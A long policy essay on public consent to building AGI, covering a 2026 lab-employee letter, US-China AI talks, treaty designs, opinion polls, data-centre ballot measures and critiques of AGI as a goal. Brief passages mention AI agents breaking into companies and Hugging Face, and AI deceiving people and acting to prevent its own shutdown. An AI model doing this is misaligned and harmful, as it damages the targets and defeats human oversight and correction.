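On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

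As Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted governments to prepare ways of coordinating later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Reece (2026) quotes their statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as stuck, because slowing down alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage.

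The letter is good evidence that people who build these systems think the ability to slow down is missing and worth having. It gives the public some reason to fund verification research before deciding about AGI. A country that develops verification tools can still choose to build AGI, but without them a joint refusal would be very hard to enforce. Signing was easy for the companies because it didn't require them to give up anything in the meantime.

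### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, which achieved little. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says China sent a delegation led by diplomats rather than technical experts. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

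At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi established the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel does not limit what either country builds, but it could be valuable if, say, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station and Beijing took it for an attack.

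Trump rejected such a limit. After the summit, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most estimates, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That attitude would rule out inspections as well as a pause. A leader who expects to win has less to gain from a deal, and the MIRI researchers concede that the deal they propose would give up America's lead.

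The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation to keep it under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

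That account comes from Bessent's interview. China's Xinhua news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding may be sincere, but neither side can check whether the other is following it while its terms are undefined. It also concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could keep to it and still build AGI.

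Chinese reactions to Amodei's September plan show another difficulty. Its third and last step was for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with proper attention to verification. But Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by warning against "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation would look like to Beijing if Washington wanted help with safety while restricting China's computing power.

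Her question is fair, because a government is unlikely to freeze its AI development while it is behind and its rival is trying to keep it there. An American offer to relax the chip controls in return for inspections might be more attractive, and Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace some of the current bans. But Washington had tightened its restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

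China has not rejected cooperation. China Daily complained that a global framework without China is "not quite global", but also said that China and the United States should work together on risks that neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. These remarks are not binding, but an American government that wanted a deal could test whether Beijing means them.

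### Deciding for everyone else

If the American and Chinese governments agreed, they would represent about a fifth of the world's people. Only the Americans, roughly one in five of that group, can vote their government out. In the United States, elected senators could reject a treaty, but a president might prefer an executive agreement that did not need their consent. The all-affected principle would also give the rest of the world a say.

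MIRI's draft treaty puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Others could join later, but the researchers want to limit how many parties can change the rules so that the council can act quickly. Countries that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. A country such as Brazil or Nigeria could either join an arrangement that two much stronger states had designed or do without the technology.

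A United Nations process would give those countries a better chance to shape the rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) records that Secretary-General António Guterres has supported an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Beijing has also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Times reports. Many of the governments voting at the UN would be unelected, but poor countries could at least object to rules before they had to comply with them.

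The usual objection to the UN is that it is slow, and this is a serious objection while AI models improve every few months. The United States or China could also veto any binding measure in the Security Council. But talks between two powers can be slow too. Washington and Moscow negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons.

The United States and China could stop development on their own at first, but the MIRI researchers estimate that developers elsewhere would then catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would need other countries' cooperation by that point, which gives those countries some power to bargain over the terms.

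Refusing AGI needs less authority than building it, so a treaty could let the two governments begin a pause between themselves but require many more countries to agree before anyone lifted it.

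## What do people say when they are asked?

No electorate has voted on whether to build AGI, so surveys are the best available evidence of what the public wants. Most measure whether people worry about AI, which doesn't show what they want done about it, because people can worry about a technology and still want to use it. Fewer surveys cover whether companies should build more powerful AI at all, and most of those are American.

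### Should anyone build it?

A few days before the November 2026 midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In September, Politico found that 48% of Americans wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

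The polling firm Data for Progress got a stronger result that month when it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, and that 63% of Republicans supported it. But the bill combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so we can't tell from the poll how many people would support either part alone.

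Between 16 and 18 September, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults and found very few who wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if its lead is large enough or China slows down too. The CBS result doesn't necessarily contradict the Data for Progress one, because a person can want better AI for medicine and still not want anyone to build a superintelligence.

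For the most detailed survey on the question, the consultancy Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It did so for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop it, either ever or until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

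That 64% includes people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it is proven safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the first group at 30%, which leaves about 34% for the second. The survey also covered "expert-level AI", which is closer to AGI and is described as matching skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is proven safe. A majority therefore opposed building either system under present conditions, but no majority wanted to rule either one out permanently.

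Opinion seems to have been fairly stable for a few years. Zhang (2019) found "mixed support" among Americans for developing high-level machine intelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters in a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. If Americans did turn against building such systems, most of the change had happened by then, well before AI agents began breaking into companies' systems in 2026. But these polls asked different questions, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

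The longest-running question in the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey is about banning sentient AI (AI that can have experiences such as pain), which is different from superintelligence. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for that ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. These percentages exclude people with no opinion, which makes support look higher than it was. In 2023 the survey also included a question about smarter-than-human AI, and 63% supported a ban.

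### How wording changes the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters several versions of the question. The table gives results from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| What voters had to answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
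| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory guardrails? | Ban 21%, guardrails 66% |
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation? | Guardrails 78%, no regulation 8% |

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. That is close to the statement that 82% agreed with, but only 21% chose the ban over guardrails. At least two-thirds of the people who preferred the ban to no regulation did not prefer it to guardrails.

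Part of the gap comes from the question format, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody offers them an alternative. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, so some people probably agreed with whichever version they saw.

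The guardrails option is also stricter than it looks. It would require companies to prevent their models from "evading human control", which amounts to a ban on smarter-than-human AI if engineers cannot yet do that. Nobody told the respondents whether such guardrails exist, so the 66% who chose this option may have wanted companies to build AGI safely, or may have supported a condition that no company can meet.

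Polls about extinction show a similar spread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in early autumn 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. According to Politico, 63% of people saw at least a moderate risk. But only 33% called the risk of extinction high in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. All three results could be accurate, and a campaigner could quote whichever one supported their case.

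### China and the benefits

The effect of mentioning China depends on the alternative the pollster offers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters from December 2025, in which 8 in 10 preferred to develop AI carefully and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. When the alternative was giving developers the freedom to innovate, in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", and 17% chose innovation. So voters care more about rivals than about the companies' freedom, but apparently less than they care about safety.

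An Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 supports that order. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The AI Policy Institute also asked voters about working with other countries on shared safety standards, after telling them that critics feared this would slow America while China carried on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% against. Most of the domestic rules in the survey had considerably more support, but this question also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, so the warning about China may not be the only reason support was lower.

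Mentioning benefits doesn't seem to persuade people. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but 57% still opposed developing it under present conditions. Those opposed may believe that the cures can wait, or that specialised AI could find them. However, 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them presumably thought extinction too far-fetched to count. Others may have misread the double negative. Small differences in surveys like this one can be noise.

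### Outside the United States

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical policies for AI at work, in policing and in war. The policies differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The survey didn't ask whether anyone should build AGI.

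Respondents chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. In China, the preference for safety was too weak to distinguish from chance. Chinese respondents also favoured national rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. This is a difficulty for supporters of a treaty, since the two governments that would have to sign first have the publics least interested in international regulation.

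Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026. Fears that AI could escape human control were definitely justified according to 18% of respondents and somewhat justified according to 41%, while 31% thought them exaggerated. Worry about losing control therefore isn't limited to Americans, but these answers don't show whether Russians would give up AGI.

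Many people elsewhere are also fairly pleased with the AI they have. Across the countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who said AI products offer more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. A worldwide vote might well go differently from an American one.

### How firm are these opinions?

Many people haven't decided how much AI matters to them. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in early summer how much AI would affect their lives, 19% said a great deal, 33% said some, 26% said a little and 12% said not at all. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally.

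The polls even differ on which age groups are most worried. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In the ABC poll, by contrast, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over, and young people were also more concerned in the AP poll. Both the questions and the samples differed. The AI Policy Institute recruited volunteers from online panels, which can give misleading results. When the AIMS researchers put their question about banning sentient AI to users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, 57% supported a ban, nine points lower than in their more representative sample.

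Some critics argue that voters know too little to decide about AGI, and voters' opinions might change if they learned more. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do. Of those with high scores, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation.

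But Bryson Gillette's test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who have read about those dangers are likely both to score well and to want caution, so the test may partly measure how much bad news a person has heard. Other kinds of familiarity with AI went with less caution. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, and 52% among those who worked in AI.

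These comparisons are between different people, so we can't tell from them how the same people's views would change if they heard evidence and argued about it. Researchers can find that out only by asking a group for its views before and after it deliberates. The result is hard to predict. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who reviewed recombinant DNA research ended up approving it with extra precautions. A group that studied AGI might also become more willing to permit it, especially if it thought the precautions would work.

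### AI in the 2026 midterms

In NBC's exit poll for the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Voters could give the same answer about every issue, and in the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten gave it about government corruption and about as many about the cost of living.

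Voters rank AI low when asked to compare it with other issues. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that AI and data centres ranked tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. A politician who ignores a majority's view of AGI may therefore lose very few votes, which helps explain why there is so little federal law despite such lopsided polls.

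The most direct votes were on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the full count for 3 November as 41 measures in ten states, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects. Early reports of 45 local measures, 33 of them passed, were based on partial results from election night. Trackers still disagree slightly about what to include. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia listed at least 50 measures for the whole year, and that 46 of the 47 decided by the day after the election went against developers.

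The measures varied. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote. A Kansas measure banned data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, and only another public vote could reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Others only capped a site's electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for 180 days. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, so they were not representative of the country.

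The industry's side had far more money. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, though that money went to Republicans and conservative groups in general as well as to candidates who favoured AI. The New Republic says that AI firms spent millions of dollars supporting both parties in Ohio races. Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigns against data centers, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 on the ballot measures. The group has a reason to exaggerate the gap, but if its estimate is even roughly right, the industry's spending achieved very little.

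### A verdict on AI or on electricity bills?

Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Democrats won the governorships of Texas and Georgia after campaigning partly on a moratorium on data centres, which could support this view. But CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit poll as showing that the elections were a clear referendum on Trump, driven largely by the economy. For the congressional elections, that interpretation fits the rankings much better.

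The ballot measures are harder to interpret. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said in a Capital B story republished by Mother Jones that people brought up data centres and utility bills almost every time he knocked on a door. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University named rising electric bills and a vulnerable grid as concerns across the state, in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The National Law Review reported that voters cared about power, the size of the buildings and having a say. A cap of 25 megawatts also treats data centres that stream films the same as those that train AI models, so it is poorly targeted for people whose main fear is superintelligence.

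Yet bills, noise and land don't explain all of the opposition. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Local nuisance presumably accounts for the difference. People who object to data centres far from home must have another reason, although it could be the national price of electricity.

The AI Policy Institute's survey is a better test. When the choice was between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and a ban on the data centre, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre's AI systems had to meet rules on safety, security, transparency and job protection, 38% did. Those rules would not lower electricity bills or reduce noise from cooling fans, so for perhaps a fifth of voters, the objection seems to depend partly on what companies do with AI, though some of them may just have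 found the word "guardrails" reassuring.

The measures most likely passed because people who disliked the bills and people who disliked AI could vote the same way. Neither group got to vote on AGI. A company that is refused permission in Urbana can build somewhere else and train the same model there. The voters clearly wanted a say before construction began, and several of the measures gave them one by requiring public approval for future projects.

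### Can a poll give permission?

Respondents rejected unregulated development in every survey that included it as an option. Only 8% chose it over guardrails and 17% chose it over a temporary ban, and only 5% of Bryson Gillette's respondents wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Because the results are consistent across such different wordings, they are about as reliable as polling can be. Given these results, a lab would find it very hard to claim that the American public supports what it is doing, and if building superintelligence requires strong public support, the polls are good evidence that this support is missing.

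These polls are much weaker evidence about what the public would choose. Garrison Lovely predicted that no public would vote for AGI, and today he might be right about the United States. But a third of Americans would accept superhuman AI once scientists agreed that it was safe, and their votes could change the result, so it might depend on when the vote took place. The result would also depend on the options offered, since a temporary ban beats no regulation by 46 points but loses to guardrails by 45. Whoever wrote the options would therefore have great power over the result.

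A favourable poll wouldn't authorise AGI either. A candidate who leads every survey still has to win the election to take office, partly because voters answer differently when the result will bind them, and partly because everyone can take part in an election, while a pollster questions only about a thousand people. Survey respondents also have no power to refuse, so the companies can read the results and carry on, as they have since 2023.

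People can oppose the labs without wanting to make the decision themselves. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

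## Is a yes or no to AGI the right question?

Some of the people who most want public control of AI think "Should anyone build AGI?" would be a bad question for a referendum. They agree that AI is political, but they think AGI is the wrong thing to decide about.

### Voting on a disputed word

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) urge fellow researchers to give up AGI as the field's guiding aim. One reason they give is what they call the illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they all use the same word.

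A vote could create the same illusion. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters reject AGI. Perhaps 35 of them don't want any system that could take most people's jobs, while the other 25 would accept one and object only to a system nobody can control. If the government then banned job-replacing systems, it would be doing what 35 of the 100 voters wanted.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues also warn of "generality debt", which means using a system's flexibility as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that orders software to read X-rays has to say what the software should detect, and can then check whether it does. A company that promises a system for every task can avoid saying what the system is for. Voters who approved AGI would be making the same omission, because they would be agreeing to a set of abilities without hearing which problems require them.

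In the earlier *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list choices that researchers make, often without discussion, when they define AGI. Most researchers test a single system working alone, although engineers could aim for something more like the collective intelligence of a group. Many also treat intelligence as skill in reaching any given goal, which leaves out the ability to see that a goal isn't worth pursuing.

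These are strong objections to AGI as a research goal, but people need less agreement to refuse something than to pursue it. Residents who disagree about what makes a good city can still agree to keep a chemical plant out of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that scholars regard privacy as a contested concept. Legislatures still pass laws to protect it. A law on advanced AI could define the systems it covers without using the word AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out a better definition of AGI, though they doubt that any single grand goal would leave room for the variety of goals they want researchers to have.

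Progress in 2026 did not answer this criticism, since experts still have no agreed test for AGI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that even "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. That may be a reason to put physical things on the ballot instead, such as data centres, which the voters of Urbana, Ohio, presumably understood.

### Who gains from talk of AGI

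The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It says the promise that AGI is almost here persuades investors to keep paying for data centres and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate by arguing that AI had the best chance of solving climate change. An argument like that can justify almost any harm, because nobody can measure the promised benefit.

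In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan adds that warnings of catastrophe help the same companies. Executives who say they are building something that could destroy humanity can present themselves as reluctant guardians who need a lot of money and few rules. Meanwhile, he says, people stop discussing how an algorithm dictates the movements of an Amazon warehouse worker. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models.

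The order shows which systems worried officials most, but not that they would have done more for warehouse workers if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. In the autumn of 2026, Americans told pollsters that they feared superintelligence and also voted on data centres with their electricity bills in mind, so people can worry about both. But legislators have limited time, and a long fight over AGI could leave them less of it to address workplace surveillance.

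A vote could also undo some of what O'Sullivan dislikes. The companies gain from talk of AGI as long as they are allowed to build it, and a vote against building it would take away what they are promising investors. O'Sullivan himself comes close to arguing for asking the question when he complains that once people accept AGI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built".

The weakest part of this criticism is now the claim that the technology doesn't work very well. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote of the "shallowness" of AI models and cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That December, Donovan (2025) described the models as "bad at math" in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* Within a year, AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts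 and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. The 76% may still be right about AGI, but the supposed weakness of current systems is no longer a good reason to dismiss the question.

The contrast between present harms and imaginary future ones has weakened too, since frontier agents have broken into real companies. Critics who deny what AI can do also risk leaving the decision to others. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI saying the left has "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam has a stake in that discussion, which is a good reason for OpenAI's opponents to join it. The question of who profits from the promise of AGI is still as pressing, particularly now that the public can buy Anthropic's shares.

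### Which way, rather than whether

In *How AI Fails Us*, published a year before ChatGPT appeared, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) objected to the idea that AI should consist of large autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. They thought building such systems would concentrate power in "an engineering elite", and wanted AI that helps people create and cooperate.

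Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, has since developed this into a programme with his colleagues David Autor and Simon Johnson. Agenda Digitale's *AI a favore dei lavoratori, non contro* summarises the five kinds of new technology they distinguish. The first makes workers better at their current tasks, and the second makes machines better at theirs. The third replaces workers, and the fourth lets less specialised people do what once took an expert. All four can leave some workers worse off. Only the fifth, which creates new tasks that need human skill, is clearly good for workers as a whole.

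Autor told a Washington audience, "We are not advocating for slowing things down", according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for 'Pro Worker-AI' Plan In New Paper* (2026). He wants to change the direction of AI. Johnson's model for doing so is the $1 million prize that an American defence agency offered in 2004 for a self-driving car, which he credits with starting that industry. 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese version of a July 2026 essay by Acemoglu, gives the example of software that predicts where pupils will struggle and leaves the teaching to teachers. It also lists policies, including equal taxes on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects and a tax on digital advertising.

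This approach has practical advantages over a vote on AGI. A government can change its tax code without getting China's agreement or defining intelligence, and it can correct a mistake in the next budget. But these policies work best while people and machines cost about the same.

Suppose a worker costs $75,000 a year before tax, and software that does the same job costs $85,000. If labour is taxed at 25% and software at 5%, the employer pays $93,750 for the worker or $89,250 for the software, and so buys the software. With a 15% tax on both, the worker is cheaper and keeps the job. But if better AI cuts the price of the software to $20,000, equal taxes no longer help. Even if the government stopped taxing labour, it would need a 275% tax on the software to make the two cost the same. Steering technology towards workers is therefore a poor substitute for deciding about AGI if AGI would be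 as cheap and capable as its builders hope.

Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. In March 2026 he accepted that AI agents were advancing faster than expected, but said they still lacked reliability and judgement, according to Bug's *Nobelovac upozorava*. Evidence since then casts some doubt on his view. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. By July 2026 the score was rising fast, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #175*, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put it at 41.3%.

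The index makes Acemoglu's forecast a risky basis for policy but doesn't refute it, because freelance projects done on a computer are a small part of the economy and the forecast allows for the years firms take to reorganise. His more important claim, that companies and governments choose what AI is for, doesn't depend on the forecast.

Acemoglu also explains the AI break-ins of 2026 differently from people who fear superintelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he suggests that labs may be creating "distorted intelligence" through the way they pursue new capabilities. If he is right, the remedy is to train models differently, which doesn't require a ban on AGI. But until labs learn to do that, a more capable model with the same distortions would be more dangerous.

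People who want to change AI's direction disagree about what the new direction should be. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher assumes that AI will become far more intelligent than people, and argues that the real choice is whether a few organisations or many control it. If the public answered only Acemoglu's question, it could get helpful AI from a single company with enormous power.

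### Refusing only the dangerous combination

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks a society can refuse AGI and still have most of what it wants from AI. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, he breaks AGI into three properties: autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth), and intelligence (competence at mental work). He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these, with more safeguards for those strong in two, and refuse systems that match or exceed top human ability in all three. He calls the permitted systems Tool AI.

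A regulator could examine the three properties separately, which avoids much of the trouble with the word AGI. The table below illustrates this with invented scores out of ten. Aguirre objects to the combination of all three, so a system's lowest score is the one that matters.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
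| Self-driving car | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Coding agent whose user approves each change | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| The same agent working alone for two days | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the regulator refused any system whose lowest score was above 7, it would allow the first three systems and refuse the last. The coding agent is the difficult case. It reads a program, edits it, runs tests and keeps going until they pass. It scores high on generality because the underlying model can also write a legal memo, and because a system that can program a computer can do most things a computer can do.

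Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists "advanced coding assistants" as examples of Tool AI. That was reasonable in 2025, when Aguirre told the podcast network TWiT that AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". A coding agent of late 2026 also waits for a request, but may then work unsupervised for a day or more. It fits better in his category for systems that do most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy". He wants society to take enormous care with systems close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, but he doesn't say exactly where a system like this would cross it.

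Aguirre does offer a test of control in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He says people should make the key decisions, and an autonomous system should come with a guarantee that includes a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A programmer who approves each change a coding agent makes meets the first requirement. If she leaves the agent running over the weekend, she needs the guarantee too, and engineers don't yet know how to determine that probability for a large AI model. Aguirre hopes mathematical proof can provide the guarantee. AI's progress in mathematics makes that less far-fetched than it was, but someone would still have to state precisely what the agent must never do.

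So the line can be drawn, but it separates two uses of the same model. A law that covers only training would miss this distinction, because the developer trains the model once and customers decide how long it runs unsupervised. Supervision is expensive, so customers have a reason to let it run unsupervised for longer. Mowshowitz reports that UpDoc has American regulators' clearance for AI agents that adjust patients' medication under a doctor's oversight. He also quotes a reader's prediction that in ten years the doctor's presence will seem absurd. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable and general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

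Aguirre expects tools to cause "huge labor displacement" even if nobody builds AGI, so a public that followed him in refusing AGI would still have to answer Acemoglu's question. In Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*, he also leaves humanity the option of going further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion.

### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that both the labs and many of their fiercest critics focus too much on what models can do. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change.

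Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years. They want to know whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, whereas enthusiasts ignore the delay and sceptics treat it as a reason to end the discussion. Besides reforming institutions in this way, Kapoor and colleagues would make society more resilient to attacks and accidents involving AI. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

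Some historical and recent evidence supports them. According to Acemoglu's essay, the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could transcribe speech with 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and incompatible software. In more recent work, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

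On this view, a vote on AGI would be a distraction, and voting no could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. For instance, a ban that left a few licensed companies with all the strongest models would then give those companies great power for no good reason.

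Slow institutions delay the effects that depend on adoption, such as new drugs or lost jobs, but not accidents in a laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or law firm had to reorganise around them. Resilience would have helped, since a better-defended company is harder to break into. Resilience works well against harms people can survive and learn from, but it offers little against a disaster nobody recovers from.

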